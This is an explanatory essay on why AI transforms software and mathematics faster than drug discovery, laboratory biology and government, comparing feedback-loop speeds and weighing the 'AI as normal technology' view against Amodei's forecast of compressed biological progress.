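# Why AI changes biology, physical science and government more slowly than software

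## How fields learn by trial, and why software learns fastest

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing some fields much faster than others. One explanation is that fields differ in how quickly and cheaply people can find out whether an idea works. A programmer can run new code and see within seconds whether it fails. A chemist with an idea for a drug must test it in cells, then in animals, then in several rounds of trials in patients, and may wait more than ten years for an answer. AI can suggest ideas to both, but the chemist still spends most of that time testing.

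By the end of 2026 the gap between software and slower fields was wide. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct a day later. AI also writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted into its products and tools as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) puts AI's share of new code at Google at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous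 autumn. Both figures measure the quantity of code, which Anthropic warns overstates the gain in productivity.

Medicine has nothing comparable yet. As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, September 2026) described a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI had become good at finding candidate molecules, but companies had the same trouble showing that these molecules work in patients as they had with any others.

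The lack of approved AI-designed drugs is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) puts the usual time from idea to pharmacy at 10 to 15 years, so a typical drug approved in 2026 began between 2011 and 2016, before any of today's AI models existed. Even if AI had started designing far better drugs in 2023, probably none would have been approved yet. Slow testing delays both the drugs and the evidence of whether AI is good at designing them.

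### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is the cycle of proposing something, testing it, measuring the result and revising the proposal. Programmers, biologists and legislators all work this way, but their loops differ greatly, most obviously in cycle time, the time from proposal to usable result. Cost per test matters separately, because a laboratory can run hundreds of slow tests at once if each is cheap.

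Noise is variation in a result that is unrelated to the idea under test. *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, a 2025 essay by Malina, a machine-learning engineer at a gene-therapy company, gives the example of a cell culture that fails to grow. Someone may have prepared the growth medium badly or added an ingredient at the wrong moment. The incubator may be warmer in one corner, the cells may have mutated, or construction next door may be shaking the bench. Each round of experiments takes days and may rule out only one cause. A programmer facing a similar failure can usually rerun the program with the same inputs, change one thing, and look inside the program while it runs, whereas biologists often have to destroy a sample to look inside it.

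Some loops also have strong serial dependence, meaning that researchers can't choose the next experiment until they have the result of the last one. Extra money and laboratories help these loops much less.

Failed tests also do more harm in some fields than in others. A crash on a programmer's own machine hurts nobody. A failed drug can injure the people who took it, which is one reason companies first test a drug on 20 to 100 people and only later enrol thousands. A new law usually applies to everyone at once, and the effects of a bad one are hard to undo.

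The last property is whether a machine can check the answer, and mathematics is the extreme case. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran several independent checking programs on Alpöge's proof. One accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, another in 27 minutes 42 seconds. The programs could not check whether the formal statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had to check that themselves, but they only had to read a definition a couple of lines long. In a mouse study, the corresponding question is whether a cure in mice is any guide to treating sick people, and that is a large part of the difficulty. Most software falls between mathematics and mouse studies. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right output, and it catches only the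 mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

### Six kinds of test compared

The table gives typical figures. Those for cells and mice are based on Malina, who reports that a simple experiment, such as putting the gene for a glowing protein into bacteria, takes a few days and costs less than $100. More interesting experiments take at least a week, and a full cycle with mice is nearly impossible in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. The trial lengths are FDA figures, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

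The accelerator row is based on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The physics laboratory CERN approved it in 1994, and its best-known discovery, the Higgs boson, came in 2012. The law row is based on the US Affordable Care Act. President Obama signed it in March 2010, and its main insurance provisions took effect in January 2014, so the first full year of results ended almost five years after the signing. The other figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

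| Test | Time for one turn | Cost of one turn | Turns in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | Seconds to minutes | Cents | About 105,000, at five minutes each |
| Cell culture experiment | Days to weeks | Under $100 for the simplest, much more for most | 52, at one week each |
| Mouse study | Two to four weeks at the fastest, often months | $1,000 and up | 13, at four weeks each |
| Human trial (one phase) | Several months to four years | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | One every two years |
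| Particle accelerator (new machine) | Decades | Billions of dollars | One every 18 years |
| Change in the law | Years | Little to draft, up to billions of dollars a year to carry out | One every five years |

The last column divides a year by the length of one loop. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a five-minute loop can run 105,120 times if an AI system runs it day and night. An eight-hour day has room for 96 of these loops, while a mouse laboratory would need more than seven years to complete 96 loops of four weeks each. Suppose a culture has failed for one of ten possible reasons, and each test rules out one. In the worst case, finding the reason takes nine tests, which is nine weeks for the biologist but 45 minutes for a programmer looking for a bug with ten possible causes.

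The length of a single trial understates how slowly drug companies learn, because a company has to wait for the whole sequence to find out whether its way of designing drugs works. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) puts that sequence at about a decade and more than $1 billion on average, with about 90 percent of drugs failing along the way. Each drug therefore gives the company only one complete test of its method per decade.

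Counting turns exaggerates the gap in some ways. A software test may return only "pass" or "fail", whereas one mouse study can measure thousands of genes and one accelerator run can produce data that physicists analyze for years. A laboratory can also run many experiments at once, which raises its throughput (the number of projects it finishes in a year) but may not reduce its latency (the time each project takes). And some work on computers is slow. Training a large AI model can take months and cost a great deal, so AI researchers testing an idea at full scale have a loop closer to a biologist's than to a web developer's.

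### Why fast checking also makes better AI

The loop limits research that people do with AI. Even if a system designs a mouse study in one minute, researchers still have to wait for the results from the mice. The loop also limits how good the AI itself becomes.

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning. Developers give a model a problem, and the model attempts it many times. A checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method needs many scores, so it works best where attempts are easy to score. Wei's July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle, for example, takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, such as coming up with a scientific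 hypothesis, which may take an afternoon to think of and years to test.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of the post, lists what makes a task checkable:

- The answer is objectively right or wrong.
- One check takes seconds.
- A checker can grade many answers at once.
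- The score follows true quality closely, with little noise.
- The score comes in degrees, so that it can rank one answer above another.

This is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the proportionality, but arithmetic shows why something like it should hold. In a modest training run of 100,000 attempts, if each software test takes five minutes, a thousand computers can score them all in a little over eight hours. At $1,000 per mouse study, the same number of scores would cost $100 million, and most of them would be noisy. Training also proceeds in rounds, since the improved model has to make new attempts, and every round with mice would add at least a few weeks.

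Anthropic runs a test that comes close to the ideal case. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Anthropic's model achieved an average speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 a newer model reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

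In a less tidy example, researchers at the same company gave a team of AI agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was scored on a scale from a known floor to a known ceiling. Two people had closed about 23 percent of the distance in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. A machine can only improve the score it is given, and that score may not measure what people care about. In this case, it took a further experiment to find out.

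People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. A programmer writes the tests before the code, and the organisers of a mathematics contest prepare the answers. Biology's best-known success with AI relied on a very expensive answer key. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, which holds shapes that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades. In *Why is AI for Biology so difficult?*, a blog post of December 2025, the researcher roserao calls that database the "one and only" of its type. For most questions in biology, roserao writes, there may be fewer than ten measurements, which different laboratories made with different techniques over 30 years. Anyone who trains a model on such a question can expect to need years of work in a wet lab, meaning a laboratory with real cells and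 chemicals, to confirm its predictions, and by then the model will be out of date.

A model that learned to reason from code and mathematics can still help a biologist by reading papers, planning experiments and writing analysis software. But checking code cannot give it the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

### Three kinds of delay

When people call a field slow, they may mean any of three delays. The first is the time it takes to find out what works. A cancer drug trial that measures survival has to follow patients long enough to see how long they live, however well it is designed. The second is the time it takes to build the equipment. Physicists knew in 1994 roughly which collisions they wanted to see in the Large Hadron Collider, but it took until 2008 to make and install the magnets and detectors and send the first beam round the ring. The third, which economists call diffusion,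 is the time organisations take to adopt a result that everyone already accepts and make the changes needed to use it.

A field that learns quickly can still be slow to put its results to use. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic lets selected organisations search their software for security holes with a restricted model, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck has already moved from finding the flaws to patching them. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof in minutes, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects in its report *AI in 2030* that new mathematical results will take years to become relevant to applied research.

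A new medicine faces all three delays. The company has to learn whether the drug works, and it may have to build a plant to make it. Then regulators have to decide whether to approve it, insurers whether to cover it, and doctors whether to prescribe it. These delays call for different remedies. Better reasoning might reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but it does little for a hospital that can't afford the new treatment. Arguments about AI and medicine also tend to confuse one delay with another. The absence of approved AI-designed drugs mostly reflects the length of trials and is not evidence that doctors would refuse to prescribe them.

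### Software engineering against drug research

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the summary of the same report from September 2025, sets software engineering beside pharmaceutical research and lists the differences. Software engineering

- has shorter cycles of trial and revision;
- needs no wet-lab experiments or clinical trials;
- rarely involves systems on which somebody's safety depends;
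- often allows an easy check that the result is roughly correct;
- has abundant training data.

Most of these are the same properties of the feedback loop, described in different words. Data is abundant partly because of the other items on the list, since a field that can test an idea for a few cents builds up a huge record of what worked. Epoch AI concludes from this list that effects on society may lag well behind what AI can do, and that few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

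Part of the report can already be checked against events in mathematics, where tests are quick. In 2025 Epoch AI gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which AI was not yet showing much progress, and it expected AI to be helping mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones by 2030. By September 2026 Anthropic had put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. The blog also described mathematicians using a machine-checked proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a version that people can follow. The Riemann proof came two months later. The forecast was much too cautious about mathematics, which is roughly the error one would expect if fast checking matters as much as the list implies. The prediction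 about drugs has not failed, but it is for 2030.

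## The view that experiments and institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society slowly even if AI itself keeps improving fast. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform whole economies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they add that people should not accept or reject their view based on how impressive new models are, because it concerns everything that has to happen after a model exists.

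### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide that process into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods. Innovation is turning them into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require changes to organisations, laws and social norms. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*.

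| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials that compare people with and without the tool | A model that can do a task may still fail at it too often |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
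| Diffusion | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

On this view, benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is general, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work. If so, progress on tasks that are easy to train on because they can be checked quickly is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

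They expect the longest lags where errors are dangerous. They earlier listed about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical models that are decades old. They found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute this to safety, because it is hard to foresee every situation in which a complex model might fail. An agency might also keep a simple model because a complex one predicts hardly any better.

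Their clearest example is a tool that Epic, a medical-records software company, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In the test data, this revealed which patients had sepsis, but in a hospital, doctors prescribe those antibiotics only after they suspect the disease. Regulators such as the FDA require evidence before a medical device can be sold, partly to catch failures like this, and collecting that evidence takes time.

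### Learning by doing

Language models got much of their knowledge from text that people had already written. Narayanan writes in his slides that learning from the internet "is over" and that AI now "needs to learn by doing."

Learning from practice can be fast. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, started with little more than the rules of chess and surpassed every human player after a few hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let companies drive in harder conditions, and the data from those drives helped them improve the software again. But this took more than two decades, because a company can't responsibly put a thousand times as many unproven cars on the road from one round to the next. Even though self-driving cars are now safer than human drivers, people still resist them, according to Kapoor, Bommasani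 and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow feedback loops in office work too. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, separately in each organisation. Privacy rules also limit how much one organisation's data can help another. The problem is worse in science and policy, where new knowledge often requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not allow such experiments to expand rapidly, and should not.

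AI might get around these limits by learning in settings where trials are cheap and applying the lessons where they are expensive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, raised this possibility in her 2025 debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games or simulations to open-ended tasks would count against the thesis. He said the same of an agent that could reliably do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

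The evidence since then is mixed. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues, writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google for withholding the prompt, the code and the logs, but accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. Agents did worse at open-ended research. When Kapoor and colleagues had them write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Both tests took place on computers, so they provide little evidence about whether skill at coding carries over to work with cells or patients.

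### The electrification of factories

The main historical precedent for this view is electricity, which was slow to make factories more productive. The economic historian Paul David examined why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and the big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's station opened.

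In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place machines near a shaft, often on several floors, even if that order didn't suit the work. When electricity came, many owners replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter factories on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of production. Workers gained more autonomy, so firms had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people. Owners were also slow to scrap steam-powered factories that still ran well.

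Firms in many industries had to find the best layout by trial and error, and testing one could mean building a factory. So the 40 years included slow feedback as well as slow adoption.

AI differs from electric motors in ways that could make the delay much shorter. Much of the delay with motors came from replacing buildings and machinery that last for decades, whereas a law firm can use a new AI model the day its developer releases it. The authors concede in their own guide that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. AI can also help write the software and training materials that its users need, while a motor can't help redesign a factory. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a mostly sympathetic reading of the essay, offers two more objections on behalf of people who expect fast change. AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, where earlier technologies made firms rebuild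 jobs around them. Nimble startups, or countries with little regulation, might also adopt AI quickly and outcompete more cautious rivals.

This view also has a logical gap, because change that starts slowly can speed up later. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, accepts that the impacts of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies, which seems right. Electrification is the better guide where the obstacles are still buildings, equipment and habits of work, which is truer of a hospital or a wet lab than of a software company.

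### What AI speeds up in a laboratory

Some working scientists have reached a similar view from their own experience. The biologist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), grants that new systems can do weeks or months of reading, hypothesis writing and data analysis in hours. But in most biomedical projects those tasks were not what took the time:

- A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if the funder accepts it at all.
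- Recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years.
- Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some diseases the animals then have to grow old before there is anything to measure.
- Ethics approvals and data agreements can take many months, and revisions for peer review can take years.

Suppose, for illustration, that reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project. If AI does them 100 times faster, the whole project gets less than 5 percent shorter, so a five-year project would end about three months early. This assumes that AI leaves the experiments unchanged. If better hypotheses made half of the experiments unnecessary, the saving would be far larger. Much of the disagreement over AI and biology is about whether that will happen.

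Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that says its laboratory can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. This supports the claim that the wet lab was the bottleneck, but it also suggests that a good part of the usual delay comes from queues and paperwork, which money and better organisation can reduce. Blekhman largely agrees and urges funders, universities and journals to speed up their procedures.

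Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they review, progress stayed constant or slowed. They liken using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Scientists can read only so many papers, so a large increase may push them towards work that is already famous and make new ideas harder to notice. AI can also spread errors. Before generative AI was common, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

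Their evidence that science has slowed is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody has a good measure of scientific progress. One of the studies they cite counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its sources. By that measure, AlphaFold was not disruptive. Other researchers have found clearer signs that progress has slowed relative to the money and people involved than that total progress has slowed.

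Later evidence fits parts of the argument. The sociologist James Evans and co-authors found that scientists who use AI write more papers, attract more citations and win promotion sooner, but that AI-aided research covers a narrower range of questions, according to *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, reports that careful human checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could also help find errors, but think journals and funders would have to reward that work.

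### A billion users

The most common objection to this view is that people adopted chatbots very quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By September 2026 the company counted 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people worldwide, a share that electricity took far longer to reach.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The study they cite estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which follows if people get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI. Even among people who had ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent used its more capable "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after their release.

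They also question the comparison with personal computers, which only 20 percent of American adults had adopted three years after the first mass-market models. Computers were expensive, while anyone who already had one could try a chatbot for free. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, agrees that the pattern looks ordinary. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, he writes that early adopters show others what is possible, and most people follow only when a tool is obviously useful.

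Some of this reply is out of date. The guide dismissed ChatGPT's early growth as curiosity and noted that the number of users had only doubled in the year after it reached 100 million. It has since grown sixfold from that 200 million. The figures for hours of use are more than two years old, and they now measure depth of use less well because an agent can work for hours on a single instruction. A worker who spends ten minutes a day with AI may be handing over a large part of the job.

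The wider economy still looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026, they reported that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers of AI, shared their view of its economic effects so far: growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and even jobs that seemed easy to automate had rising employment and pay. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. It should be higher if AI were already making the average worker much more productive.

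### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

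Epoch AI was too cautious about mathematics partly because it extended the trends on benchmarks where AI was already improving and offered the result as a minimum. It had no such trend to extend for proving important new theorems. The same report was right about where the gains would come first, since it said that mathematics had few experimental bottlenecks and was especially likely to benefit from AI.

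These misses do limited damage to the view that experiments and institutions set the pace, because that view is about AI's effects, not its capabilities. Two facts count more strongly against it. The first is how quickly AI spread in software. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the impact of AI on real software engineering "appears to be modest". That may have been true then, but within about a year AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Their argument predicts the shortest delay in software, which has fast feedback and few regulators, but they had expected diffusion to take decades. The second is revenue, which tracks adoption better than benchmarks do. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that in July, at $100 billion. That was still less than a thousandth of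 world output.

Epoch AI's drug forecast is still unresolved, and it won't do much to settle the argument even if it comes true. The drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 were already in development in 2025, so most people who expect AI to transform medicine could accept the forecast. It also assumes that drug approval rules won't change. Epoch AI's broader prediction is that physical research will have advanced proportionally less than digital research by 2030. That prediction is a better test, and it is holding up so far.

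Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of testing can change. In November 2026, they and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani complained that people often point to clinical trials as the bottleneck and then stop thinking. They want researchers to go on to ask how drug testing could become faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers.

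## The view that abundant intelligence shortens most delays

Another group of writers accepts that experiments and institutions slow AI down, but expects a huge supply of intelligence to get round most of these obstacles within years. In the best-known version, the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Amodei has worked as a biologist and is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI.

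The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and can run laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. AI now meets part of the definition, because it can prove famous open theorems. But it is far from clear that the 5 to 10 years have begun, so the lack of AI-designed cures in 2026 does not count against the forecast.

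### Five limits on intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to labour is how much more a business would produce with one more worker and no other change. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much additional progress more intelligence would bring with everything else held fixed. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little because data or social factors already limit the pace of progress.

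He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, and suggests ways round most of them.

| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Build better instruments, such as a bigger accelerator |
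| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, small errors grow too fast for anyone to predict far ahead | Often none, though new tools can isolate one part of a complicated cell |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for drug trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

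Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely in the short run. Over several years, he expects AI to weaken all of them except the physical laws. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise most of these limits, but they disagree with Amodei about how quickly the limits will weaken.

Amodei also thinks biologists underrate AI because they picture it analysing data that people have collected. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, including choosing experiments, directing the people or robots who run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. Speeding up only the reading and analysis would shorten most projects very little, so his forecast depends on AI making many experiments unnecessary or replacing slow methods with fast ones.

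### The argument for a tenfold gain

Amodei builds the forecast on a claim about where progress in biology comes from. In outline:

1. A few discoveries drive most progress. He guesses that there is about one major discovery a year, and that together they account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things precisely, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, and CRISPR, a method of editing genes.
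2. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searching.
3. Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
4. Successful projects often start small, with little money, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than resources.
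5. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.

If this is right, a million tireless, brilliant researchers should find such tools much faster. Amodei guesses at least ten times faster, and he thinks most other progress in biology and medicine follows from the tools.

Amodei doubts that AI will deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be at least a hundredfold gain. Every experiment takes some minimum time, and researchers need some minimum number of rounds to learn what they cannot work out by reasoning. If a new tool takes six rounds of mouse experiments at two months each, the project lasts a year unless researchers find a way to use fewer rounds or do without the mice. A decade has room for ten such projects in a row, and for any number side by side. He therefore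 sees a much firmer limit on how quickly one project can finish than on how much research can be done in total.

The results he expects include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He admits in a footnote that if AI did double the lifespan, people might not be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years.

### How well the premises hold up

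The claim that a few tools drive most progress is plausible, but the figures are Amodei's own guesses. It also concerns discovery, and patients benefit from discoveries only much later. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. If AI made ten such discoveries a year and each still took 11 years to reach patients, medicine would look much the same at the end of Amodei's decade. He replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect could get through them in about a year, as the Covid vaccines did.

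Repeat discoveries by the same scientist are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because one famous discovery brings more grants, better students and earlier access to new equipment, all of which make a second more likely. Katalin Karikó, whose work made mRNA vaccines possible, is a counterexample, because she had neither grants nor reputation when she did much of it. But her case also weakens the argument that more intelligence would shorten most delays. Amodei cites the mRNA work as a discovery delayed by lack of support. A brilliant researcher already had the idea but lacked money and attention. More intelligence would have helped only if it had led funders to support her or made their support unnecessary.

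CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that could have come earlier, but its history supports his case less than his summary suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium, but nobody knew what they did. In 2005 several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could see this only because other laboratories had by then sequenced many viruses and bacteria. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria from viruses. Researchers found the last important part of the system in 2011 and turned it into an editing tool in 2012. So for much of the 25 years from 1987 to 2012, scientists lacked data and experimental results they needed. A genius in 1990 could not have worked out the answer from published research alone, though one who could order experiments might have found it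 many years sooner.

The evidence for the fourth premise suffers from selection bias, because people tell stories about low-budget projects that succeeded and don't count the ones that failed. The fifth may be right, but the tools are less independent than they appear in a list, since CRISPR depended on cheap sequencing. Pursuing ten times as many projects also takes about ten times as much laboratory work, unless each project needs fewer experiments.

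The premises make it likely that returns to intelligence in biology are high, but they don't establish a factor of ten. The factor could easily be three or thirty.

### Whether the laboratory has to improve first

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks he gives too little attention to laboratory work. In *Levers for Biological Progress* (November 2024), McCarty argues that biologists must first make experiments faster and cheaper and collect much better data, without which AI could not reach its full potential.

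Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in almost every experiment in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. A protein with 1,000 building blocks takes 3,000 letters of DNA, so the DNA to test one new design of that size costs about $300. An AI system could produce a million such designs in an afternoon, but the DNA to test them all would cost $300 million.

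Biologists also can't predict the results of simple experiments. They can't tell whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the rest survived and seemed entirely normal. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction, and to find this, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on the dish.

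The two men disagree less than this suggests. McCarty asks for better measurement tools, and Amodei expects AI to speed up discoveries of that kind. McCarty grants that AI would probably help people remove the bottlenecks sooner, though he thinks they could do it without AI. His point about missing data applies best to specialised models like AlphaFold, which have to learn from thousands of measurements. A general system that reasons like a good scientist could start with the same poor data that human scientists have and decide what to measure next. The example of the leaking gasket is harder to answer, because finding the leak took months of work at a bench, and even a brilliant AI in a datacenter would have needed somebody to look.

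### Why AI might not stop at the level of a genius

Some critics think Amodei's forecast is too conservative. He describes AI systems somewhat smarter than the best humans, and his forecast keeps them near that level for 5 to 10 years. The critics see no reason for progress to stop there. Smarter systems could design still better AI, build far more computers, and invent machines that run experiments faster. One critic suggests that even humanoid robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with instructing human workers.

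Amodei anticipates some of this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably be used to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other limits take over as intelligence grows. The critics reply that he can't be confident of this, because AI would put many times more thought into each obstacle than humanity has ever spent on any subject, and nobody knows which obstacles would remain. His own framework gives them some support, since if intelligence gets round limits over time, more intelligence should usually get round them sooner.

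Amodei also leaves unclear whether he is predicting what AI could do or what people will let it do. He writes that his pace is probably near the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". If that is part of his reason for expecting no more than a tenfold gain, somebody has to hold AI back, and he does not explain who. Elsewhere in the essay he says the development of AI seems inevitable and attributes it to powerful market forces.

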